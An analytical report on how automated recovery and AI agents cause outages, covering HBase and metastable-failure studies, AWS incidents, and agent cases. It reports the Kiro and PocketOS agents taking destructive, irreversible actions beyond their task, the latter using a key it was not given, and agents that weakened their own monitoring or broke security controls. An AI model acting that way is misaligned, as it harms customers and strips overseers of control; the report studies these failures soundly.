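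Counts of outages also make operators look worse than repair software, because operators carry out risky upgrades and configuration changes that the software never attempts. To compare error rates, a company would have to know how many changes of each kind people and programs made.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Facebook withheld the absolute number of failures and gave repair rates for a single month. Microsoft reported its savings only as percentages because the underlying interruption rates were confidential. A company whose repair software performed badly would have little reason to write a paper about it. These papers include some unfavorable results, such as the 51 unsuccessful attempts at Microsoft, but the industry's average success rate is probably lower than the rates they report. All three companies have large engineering teams and thousands of similar machines,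 which make automatic repair easier to develop and test.

Microsoft's method could provide the missing comparison with people. Narya already assigns suspect machines at random among several automatic actions, and one group could instead go to operators with good tools. If people mishandled 2% of cases and software 1%, each group would need about 2,300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Narya handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day, so there would be enough cases. The test would mainly require operators' time, and it would have to exclude faults that leave a person too little time to respond.

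## Surveys of failures caused by recovery

A failed repair can do more damage than the original fault. In May 2021, a single empty log file began crashing servers one after another in a customer's installation of HBase, a database that spreads its data over many machines. HBase servers record changes in log files so that another server can take over after a crash. According to the developers' bug report, *HBASE-25898*, the file had failed to close properly, and HBase carried on because it had already saved all the changes. When a server later tried to read the file, the code meant to recover it ran without the file's location, and the resulting error shut the server down.

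After an empty file crashed one server, HBase moved that server's work to healthy servers, as it does after any crash. The work included the empty file, so the next server read it and crashed too. Li, Cai and Lou (2026) explain in *Pilot Execution* that this loop eventually brings down every server in the cluster. Moving the work is the right response when a machine is broken, but here the fault was in a file that moved with the work. Deleting the file would have stopped the crashes.

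### How repairs enlarge faults

HBase's recovery wrongly treated a fault in the work as a fault in the machine. Microsoft's Azure cloud did the same on 29 February 2012. *Failure Recovery*, by Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, describes how a bug stopped virtual machines from starting. The system treated the physical servers as faulty, took them out of service and restarted their virtual machines on other healthy servers, where the same thing happened.

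A repair can also cause an overload, most often through retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a simple case in which a server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the rate of new requests to 15 a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. With room for 150 requests in its queue, the server stayed overloaded.

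A request at the back of a full queue waits 15 seconds. By then, the client has given up on it and sent more copies. Five new requests a second, each sent up to six times, make up to 30 a second, three times what the server can handle. The queue therefore stays full, and the server keeps producing answers that arrive too late. When the researchers cut the queue to 35 places, the server recovered. The longest wait was then about 3.5 seconds, so the server answered most of the requests that got into the queue in time.

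An incomplete repair stops halfway or leaves something out. In HDFS, the file system that HBase uses, recovery code ignored an error and left some storage areas only partly set up. The recovery seemed to have worked, much as a plausible patch seems correct because it passes the tests.

Two repair mechanisms can also conflict. RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, could fail to replace a lost main server if health checks ran while it was promoting a standby. The developers solved this by delaying the checks until the new main server was in place. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of faults as cycles in which parts that are stable on their own keep destabilising one another. For example, one program might restart slow servers while another moves their load to the rest, which then slow down and get restarted too.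 On a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, a cycle of this kind made the number of active servers swing up and down without the usual signs of overload.

These problems need different fixes. Reducing the load ends a retry storm, but it would not have stopped the HBase cluster's servers from crashing, because any server that read the file would have crashed regardless of its load.

### Seventy-five failed recoveries

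Li and colleagues looked for failures caused by recovery in the bug reports of eight widely used systems, including HBase, HDFS and RabbitMQ. They searched critical-priority reports from production use for words such as "recovery", "failover" and "retry", and found 75 recovery failures. About 41% made the service unavailable and 13% lost data.

Automatic recovery accounted for 61% of the failures (about 46 cases) and manual recovery for 39% (about 29). These shares do not show which kind fails more often per attempt, because nobody knows how many recoveries of each kind succeeded. If both kinds of failure were equally likely to enter the sample, automatic recovery had the lower failure rate as long as it ran more than about 1.6 times as often as manual recovery. It probably ran far more often than that, since these systems retry and fail over without waiting for an operator. Even the true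 rates would not be a fair comparison, because operators tend to get the faults that automation could not handle.

In the survey, a "manual" failure is one in which a person started the recovery, for example with a command that repairs inconsistent copies of data. The reports come from lists of software bugs, and an operator who typed the wrong command would have little reason to file one, so the manual failures also don't measure how often operators make mistakes. The survey is therefore mostly about faulty recovery software, whether a person or the system started the recovery.

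In 92% of cases the failure spread beyond one thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in a program. In 30% of cases it spread only to other threads in the same program, and in 62% it reached another program or service. Failures that stay in one thread are less likely to become critical and enter the sample, so the 92% may overstate how often failures spread. Still, this spread helps explain why developers miss these problems, since testing one component on its own would not reveal them.

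Li and colleagues judged that minor changes to the recovery would have avoided 63% of the failures. In 19% of the failures, the recovery could have ignored an unimportant error, and in 18% it could have spread its work more evenly. Changing a setting would have been enough in 14%, and reordering the steps in 12%. They made this judgement after the developers had found the cause, whereas an operator in the middle of an outage would have had to guess which change to make.

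### A dry run in the live system

Li and colleagues built PILOT to replace that guess with a test. It rehearses a recovery inside the live system before the real one runs. PILOT sends a marked request along the path the real recovery would take. On every server the request reaches, temporary threads run a version of the recovery code on the server's current data, but their writes go to a separate copy that only the rehearsal can see. Where the real code would shut the server down, the rehearsal version reports the error instead. If a temporary thread holds something a real thread needs, the rehearsal stops at once. PILOT then reports any problems, and the operator can go ahead with the recovery, change the plan or give up.

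In a reconstruction of the HBase incident, rehearsing the recovery triggered the same error on the next server without crashing it. Deleting the faulty file then let the real recovery finish.

For a wider test, the researchers drew 500 reports at random from nearly 10,000 in five systems. They found 35 suitable recovery failures and could reproduce 20 of them. PILOT exposed 17 of the 20, while four older methods, including trying the recovery on a few machines first, together exposed nine. Adjusting the recovery avoided the failure in 14 of the 20 cases, including one that PILOT had missed.

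PILOT's three misses all show limits of rehearsing a recovery. In one, the damage built up over many rounds of recovery, but PILOT rehearses only one round. In another, the recovery code ignored the HDFS error, so there was nothing to report. The third failure broke an unwritten rule about the state of the data, and PILOT did not check that rule.

Rehearsing a recovery makes users wait longer. For recoveries longer than ten seconds, the rehearsal and the real recovery together took 17.63% longer on average than the recovery alone. The largest delay was 43 seconds, on a recovery of a little over four minutes. The added time is this small because the real recovery reuses data the rehearsal already transferred and results it already calculated. Shorter recoveries took at most a few seconds longer, but one that normally needed 0.6 seconds took more than twice as long.

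The 85% success rate probably does not apply to recovery failures in general, because the researchers tested only failures with complex interactions between components, which PILOT is designed to expose. A rehearsal may also time out when real threads compete heavily for the same resources, as they might in an overload. The researchers did not compare operators working with and without PILOT, so the test does not show how many bad recoveries operators would have stopped on their own.

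### First, do no harm

Guo and colleagues argued in 2013 that recovery should follow the medical maxim "first, do no harm", because it may be better to leave a fault alone than to risk a catastrophe by treating it. If Azure had not restarted the failed virtual machines, some customers would have lost their work, but the other servers would have kept running. Guo and colleagues used public reports of eight major outages at companies including Microsoft, Google and Facebook to show how recovery can cause failures, but they did not say what share of all outages involved recovery.

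They wanted recovery to take account of the whole system, work more slowly when many parts fail at once, and stop when it is making the failure worse, but they did not recommend doing nothing as a general policy. The last rule can require very little information, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that the work causes one crash in 1,000 and the machine causes the rest, and that a healthy server has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing by coincidence just after it takes over. After the first crash, moving the work to another server is clearly sensible. If that server crashes too, the chance that the work is to blame rises from 0.1% to about 91%. A program that stopped after two crashes in a row would leave some data unavailable but save the other servers.

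Stopping is harder to get right when each part measures only its own load. In December 2010 a bug crashed 20% of Skype's clients, including at least a quarter of those that helped other users find one another. The surviving helpers became overloaded and shut down to protect the computers they ran on, and each shutdown left more work for the remaining helpers. Guo and colleagues propose that an overloaded machine keep working at a steady rate and turn away only the excess.

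Recovery can also do harm by hiding a fault. In a Google system that kept several copies of its data, someone had misspelled the identity of one machine, so it could never join the group. The mistake stayed hidden because the other machines carried on normally, but the system could now survive only one further failure instead of two. Guo and colleagues therefore wanted an audit to check whether each fault that recovery had dealt with was already known.

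### Error handling in the worst failures

Doing nothing after an error is safe only if the system can safely stay in its current state. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes an error in HBase that occurred while the database was splitting a large table, after it had removed the record of the old part but before it had created the new ones. The error handler only logged the error, and the data was lost. The developers fixed this by adding a retry, a mechanism that causes overloads elsewhere.

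Yuan and colleagues studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five data storage and processing systems. They called 48 of them catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the system had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

About 54% of the failures with wrong error handling became catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest. The difference is too large to be due to chance, though 21 of the 48 catastrophes occurred in HBase. A study of Azure, quoted in a blog post by Mytton, attributes 31% of incidents caused by bugs to wrong or missing detection and handling of component failures. That figure is close to the 25%, although the study was not limited to catastrophes.

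Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error, shut down the whole cluster for too broad a range of errors, or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. In one case, a user had to log in to 4,000 machines one by one to stop hung programs because the code had been left unfinished. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the problem. People wrote this code, so these are designers' errors that had no effect until the system needed to recover.

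The study could not measure how often error handling fails because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, its sample excluded errors that the systems handled correctly.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Engineers call a failure "metastable" if it continues after the event that started it has ended, as in the simulated retry storm. The starting event is called the trigger, and the feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded is called the sustaining effect. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies the loop as the root cause, so removing the trigger does not end the failure.

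Researchers looking for metastable failures searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. Most of the outages with a known length lasted hours, and one lasted three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Because the researchers were looking only for metastable failures, these figures do not show what share of all outages are metastable. The researchers give that share only for Amazon Web Services (AWS), where at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures.

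About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration or an undetected bug, and automatic mechanisms then often kept the overload going. Engineers usually had to end it by turning away some of the load. Here too, the recorded cause depends on which event an investigator counts.

Huang and colleagues also calculated a load below which a system cannot get stuck. If C is its normal capacity, and feedback can multiply the load by at most w and divide the capacity by at most v, the safe load is

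C / (w × v).

With at most two retries per request, the load can triple, so a server that handles 300 requests a second is safe below 100 if its capacity does not shrink. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. In the simulated example, six attempts per request put the limit at about 1.7 requests a second, well below the normal load of five. A server below the limit is guaranteed to recover, but one above it may also recover, as the server with the short queue could.

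Few companies would leave two thirds of their machines idle to meet such a limit, and Huang and colleagues say that operators knowingly run systems above it because this is more efficient. Changing the order of work may cost less than keeping machines idle. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a server can escape the retry storm if it answers new requests before retries. An earlier paper, *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), proved for a simplified model that a system can get stuck only if it contains a feedback loop. An ordinary queue also contains a loop and is harmless, so finding a loop is not enough to show that a system can get stuck.

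Isaacs and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, say that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. They give no figures, but their claim is compatible with the surveys, which include only cases where those mechanisms failed.

### Hochstein's conjecture

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, a 2017 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual fix for a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose was to improve reliability. Hochstein's examples were three AWS outages. *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), on the same blog, adds a fourth outage, in which five reliability mechanisms interacted badly.

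Hochstein gives four outages that fit the conjecture but did not count those that don't, so the examples do not show that most outages fit it. The conjecture also sets no threshold for system reliability or incident size, so its supporters could explain away almost any exception.

Even if the pattern is real, it may only reflect the removal of simpler failures, just as operators' share of failures rises when automation prevents machine faults. If a company has 100 major incidents a year, five of which fit the conjecture, and it prevents 94 of the other 95, the share that fits rises from 5% to 83%, although manual fixes and reliability mechanisms are as dangerous as before.

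Part of the pattern is also true almost by definition, because if a service has a defence against every ordinary fault, an ordinary fault can bring it down only when a defence fails. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 597 outages at 32 internet services and asked why outages still happen when services have so many spares. They answered, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Paper Review* (2016), that spares help only if the whole chain of recovery, beginning with detection, works perfectly.

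Hochstein's wording covers both safeguards that fail to stop a fault, like the empty error handlers in Yuan and colleagues' study, and safeguards that do damage, like HBase's failover, which spread a fault. Only the second kind is evidence against having the safeguard at all. A better test would count the major incidents of each kind per year as a company adds automatic repair, rather than each kind's share of all major incidents.

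The conjecture is more useful as advice about where to look for causes of failure. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein argues that rare changes are especially dangerous because the tools for them are less developed and people have less practice making them. Manual fixes in highly reliable systems are often rare changes, and Bainbridge's argument about lost skill also suggests that they are dangerous.

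Having AI agents make these fixes would not remove the risk. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* predicts incidents in which agents try several repairs, make the problem worse and only then call a person. That person would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had since done to the system.

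## Case reports of operators, automation and AI agents causing outages

A case report follows one outage from the first mistake to the last repair, which surveys of failures seldom do. It can establish how the failure happened and which safeguard would have stopped it. One good case can also disprove a general claim, such as that self-repairing systems never cause problems that only people can fix. Surveys can show which kinds of recovery failure recur, but neither they nor case reports can show how often failures happen or whether people would have caused fewer.

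The published cases are also unusual. AWS commits to publishing a report only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers or involves a total power failure or a major network failure. It lists 18 reports, for events between April 2011 and October 2025. Two of them are useful to compare because an operator's command caused one outage and a fault in automatic maintenance caused the other.

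### A wrong input

On the morning of 28 February 2017, the team that ran S3, AWS's storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised team member following an established playbook entered a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, one that tracked where every stored object in the region was and one that found space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they had to be completely restarted, and S3 could not answer requests in the meantime. AWS had designed S3 to lose servers with little effect on customers, but it had not completely restarted either part in the larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, so restarting them and checking S3's records took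 longer than expected. S3 was working normally again after four hours and 17 minutes. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because the tool for updating it relied on S3.

After this typing mistake, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the service below its minimum capacity. An operator can still enter the wrong number, but these limits reduce the damage it can do.

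### An empty address record

The second outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The fault was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's records in the domain name system (DNS), which programs use to find the addresses of a service's machines from its name. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, and they change as machines fail or join, so people could hardly keep them up to date by hand.

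AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that control which machines receive traffic. The Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive it. Three copies of the Enactor apply the plans independently from separate locations, so that if one fails, the others can continue. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one by one and finally deletes plans that are much older than its own.

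The failure happened in four steps. The plan numbers here are invented.

1. The first Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts to apply it, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner goes on producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applies plan 140 to every address.
3. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check was correct at the start but is now out of date.
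4. The second Enactor begins its clean-up, finds that plan 100 is far older than plan 140, and deletes it. Plan 100 is the one in use, so the main address now leads nowhere.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. If the first Enactor had repeated its check as part of each update, it would have left plan 140 in place. If the clean-up had skipped plans in use, DynamoDB would have had an old list of machines, many of which probably still worked, instead of an empty one.

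The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but not against this fault, because all three followed the same rules. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source of the problem and had restored them by 2:25 a.m. That repaired the original fault, but other services still had problems.

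| Affected part of AWS | Period of trouble | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Engineers restored the DNS records |
| Management of physical servers | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines |
| Network settings for new virtual machines | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | Engineers reduced the load |
| Load balancers | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover |

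The server-management system collapsed while it was recovering. It holds a temporary lease on each physical server and renews the lease every few minutes through a check that needs DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts expired before they were complete. Each expired attempt created more work, as in the retry storms described earlier.

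AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further damage. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted new work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues.

The load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, failed because of their health checks. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed their checks, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work delayed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the failover until 9:36. The healthy machines then returned to service, and the failover stayed off for over four hours, until engineers turned it back on at 2:09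 p.m.

A safeguard on AWS's support site also failed during the outage. The site could bypass the system that supplied account information if that system's responses were unsuccessful, but the system gave invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### What the two AWS outages share

The 2025 outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, more than three times as long as the one in 2017. The two outages began in different services, so their lengths alone don't show that automation's mistakes are worse than an operator's. Engineers had to end each stage of the 2025 outage, but they were dealing only with what the automation had failed to handle, so this doesn't prove that people are better at repair.

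In both cases, engineers took hours to recover from a mistake that took moments, partly because they had little practice at recovery. In 2017 they had to do a full restart that nobody had done for years, and in 2025 they had to recover from a collapse without a written procedure. Bainbridge's argument about rare emergencies applies even to very capable staff. After the second outage, AWS began building a test of the server-management system's recovery.

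AWS chose similar safeguards. In 2017 it limited how fast an operator's tool could remove servers. In 2025 it said it was adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks failed. Such limits work whether a person or a program makes the mistake, so they are especially relevant to AI agents, which can act as quickly as other software and choose among many of the actions open to an operator.

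### Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in mainland China.

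Rebuilding a system from scratch can be a sensible repair because, like a restart, it returns the system to a known state. In a test environment nobody would notice the downtime, but customers were using this system, so Kiro's choice was a bad one. The incident does not appear on AWS's list of public reports, so outsiders can't tell what problem Kiro was trying to solve or whether it had a less disruptive option.

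Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same access. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer using it had broader permissions than expected. No second person gave approval, which AWS would normally have required.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event was extremely limited, prompted no customer inquiries and led to new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that AI tools had been involved in a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

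The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the cause of the interruption. Amazon points to the permission and its critics to the agent's decision, but both were necessary. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment, and peer review would guard against that too. But an engineer who knew that customers depended on the system would probably have looked for a less drastic repair first. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would need to count both changes and failures, with and without AI.

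Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of promoting AI tools and then blaming its engineers when the tools fail. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, also points out that peer review needs people, while Amazon has laid off thousands. The time reviewers spend on this safeguard reduces the time the agent saves. Quinn mainly criticizes how Amazon assigns blame, and does not consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusually frequent.

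The argument resumed in March 2026 after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. According to Quinn, an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the staff meeting about the incidents. When a person carries out an agent's bad advice, the incident can be counted as either user error or AI error, so statistics on AI-related outages depend heavily on who records them.

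### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database with one command, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gives an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do this, it searched for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file.

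This was worse than a typing slip because the agent chose an irreversible action that nobody had asked for, used a key it had not been given for the task, and did not check what the volume contained. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A command to a hosting company falls outside the wording of that rule but clearly within its purpose.

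Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He blamed Railway, saying it offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process of creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more access than its task required.

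Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions sent through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later did recover it, as Tom's Hardware also reports, but Crane's first account does not mention the recovery.

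A developer with the same token could have deleted the volume with the same command, but seems less likely to have searched unrelated files for a key and used it without asking. Abdelwahab also argues that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and get help, while agents often carry on and may make things worse. This matches some of the experiments described earlier, but Railway has an interest in emphasising the agent's part in the failure, and it doesn't compare agents with its human users. People have also deleted live databases, and the delay would protect their data equally.

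When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the language model generated it in response to a question, with the outcome already in its context. The record of the command is much better evidence of what happened.

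A record like this is useful only if the agent can't interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Weakened monitoring can make an agent's later mistakes harder to find. A person who administers a monitoring system could also weaken it, so neither agents nor employees should have permission to change the systems that monitor them.

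### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations suffered outages within days of one another in November 2026. The best accounts point to several different causes, though many people suspected a common one involving AI.

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A defect from July that extra traffic exposed |
| 13 November | US air traffic communications | A contractor's router installation |
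| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking systems | A bug, reportedly in software released that day |
| Same week | A communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) | A badly applied security patch, according to a senator's office |

Only the last two cases have a reported link to hurried security patches. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports JPMorgan's explanation that a software bug affected its internal hardware systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official, quoted by Fox Business, who traced the outage to a software release earlier that day. Neither explanation mentions a security patch.

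The link between the outages and patching comes from politicians and officials. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to badly implemented patches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also connected JPMorgan's disruption to patching, and compared the disruption to the sore arm that follows a vaccination (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). These statements are compatible with the bank's, because a security patch can contain a bug. A hurried patch is therefore the most likely explanation, but it rests on second-hand accounts rather than a technical report from JPMorgan.

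There may also have been fewer bank outages than the headlines suggested. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and others reported problems, but a JPMorgan spokesperson said those banks were affected only where they had transactions with JPMorgan. Counting complaints can therefore make one faulty release look like an industry-wide failure.

AI's clearest role was finding the flaws. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Security specialists quoted there said companies were installing emergency patches within hours, often without complete testing. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

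So people did at least some of this work, and the accounts of the bank and NSA outages do not attribute the deployment to an autonomous agent or identify who wrote the faulty code. People may have written it, or they may have approved code or advice from an AI tool without seeing what else it would affect. Forlini found it hard to divide responsibility between people and the AI tool. AI-written patches have often been faulty in tests, but that does not establish that one caused these outages.

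The number of changes alone could have raised the risk. In an invented example where each change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a company that makes 60 changes in a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage. With 1,200 changes, the chance is about 70%. Hurried testing would raise the risk further. A company can reduce the risk by delaying less urgent patches, but attackers may then exploit the flaws it has left open. About 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. Slowing down would be much easier if companies could tell in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

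Microsoft attributed its own outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and saw no sign that AI agents had acted. The July fix had spread gradually to servers worldwide and worked for more than three months before failing. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones.

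The outage is, however, another example of automatic recovery spreading a fault. About 15 hours before it, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the network gateway that also handled email. This was a routine failover, but nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Each remaining server therefore carried about 16% more traffic than usual, plus the load from Teams. When peak American traffic exposed the defect and servers began to fail, the system sent their work to the others. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding in less than two hours.

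As servers came back, waiting requests overwhelmed them and they failed again, so engineers had to install a fix in batches and restore traffic gradually. The outage disrupted email for almost 24 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to shrink the areas in which a failure can spread and to change how Teams traffic responds to failures.

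The air traffic outage began when a technician made a planned change. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) summarises testimony by Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration. He said the technician had trouble configuring a new router but went ahead, unaware of a defect in the main fibre-optic line. The installation flooded the network through a backup copper line and disrupted 17 of 22 regional control centres. The contractor, L3Harris, emphasised an incompatibility between two kinds of router, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). As with Kiro, the two accounts differ over whether to stress the action or the conditions that made it harmful.

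### Should agents respond first?

Some engineers want AI agents to handle incidents before anyone calls a person. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies set alarm thresholds high and ignore weak signals because engineers' attention is scarce. He says an agent could examine far more signals, dismiss false alarms, investigate several explanations at once and fix what it can. It would page an engineer only for a problem it could not solve, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company around this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

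Anthropic already uses an AI agent in a limited way. In its *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, saving what the engineer expected to be an hour's work. This account comes from the company that sells the agent, and a mistaken diagnosis of a test problem does less immediate harm than a wrong action on a live service.

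Lorin Hochstein replied to Tane the next day on Surfing Complexity. He agreed that agents would resolve many incidents successfully, but worried that they could make a complex incident worse before anyone called an engineer. He could imagine engineers having to fight agents that kept attempting repairs. Hochstein had argued in 2017 that safeguards contribute to many major failures of reliable systems. In the reply, he added that better models might behave less predictably, and cited OpenAI's account of agents that had broken through security controls to complete their tasks. He wrote that a colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, whereas people have little experience predicting what an agent will do.

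Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether agents will call for help in time. PocketOS's agent did not, which shows that the danger is real but not how common it is. Tane would have the agent submit many of its repairs for an engineer to approve, with an explanation of why each is safe. This would prevent some of the damage Hochstein fears, if the engineer can judge the explanation. Approval also takes time, and a failing service may need the repair sooner.

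An AI agent can save engineers work without reducing downtime for users. Suppose that 1,000 alerts consist of 900 false alarms, 90 ordinary faults and 10 difficult ones. Dismissing the false alarms saves engineers a great deal of work but prevents no downtime. If the agent also repairs each ordinary fault 20 minutes sooner than an engineer would, it saves 30 hours of downtime. But if it makes two of the difficult faults last 15 hours longer each, it cancels that saving. Engineers could still get more sleep while users had as much downtime as before, most of it in two long outages.

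Tane suggests that companies start by giving an agent read-only access and letting it investigate their noisiest alert. For two weeks, the agent would post its conclusion before an engineer looked, and the company would count how often the engineer found something the agent had missed. This trial is cheap and safe, but it favours the agent, because engineers who have seen its answer may not look much further, and the count leaves out its false conclusions. Its performance on an alert that everybody ignores also reveals little about how it would handle difficult incidents. A stricter trial would have the engineer and the agent diagnose each incident separately, and would include simulated emergencies in which the right decision is to leave the system alone and call someone.

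## How engineers, regulators and AI developers assess the risk

A company that lets software repair a live service has to judge the risk before a repair goes wrong. Engineers have established methods for this, but most were designed for systems that stay the same after approval. Medical regulators have adapted approval to software that keeps changing. AI developers now face a harder version of the problem because their models help build the next ones.

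### Assessing one self-repairing service

Suppose a hospital's appointment service has ten web servers, a main database and a standby copy. A repair program restarts servers that fail their health checks and switches to the standby if the main database stops. An engineer might begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

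| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server hangs and the program restarts it | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| The program restarts busy but healthy servers | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| The repair program stops and nobody notices | 5 | 3 | 9 | 135 |
| The standby takes over without the latest appointments | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The hung server, the reason for buying the repair program, has the lowest product of the four failures. The other three come from the program or from relying on it.

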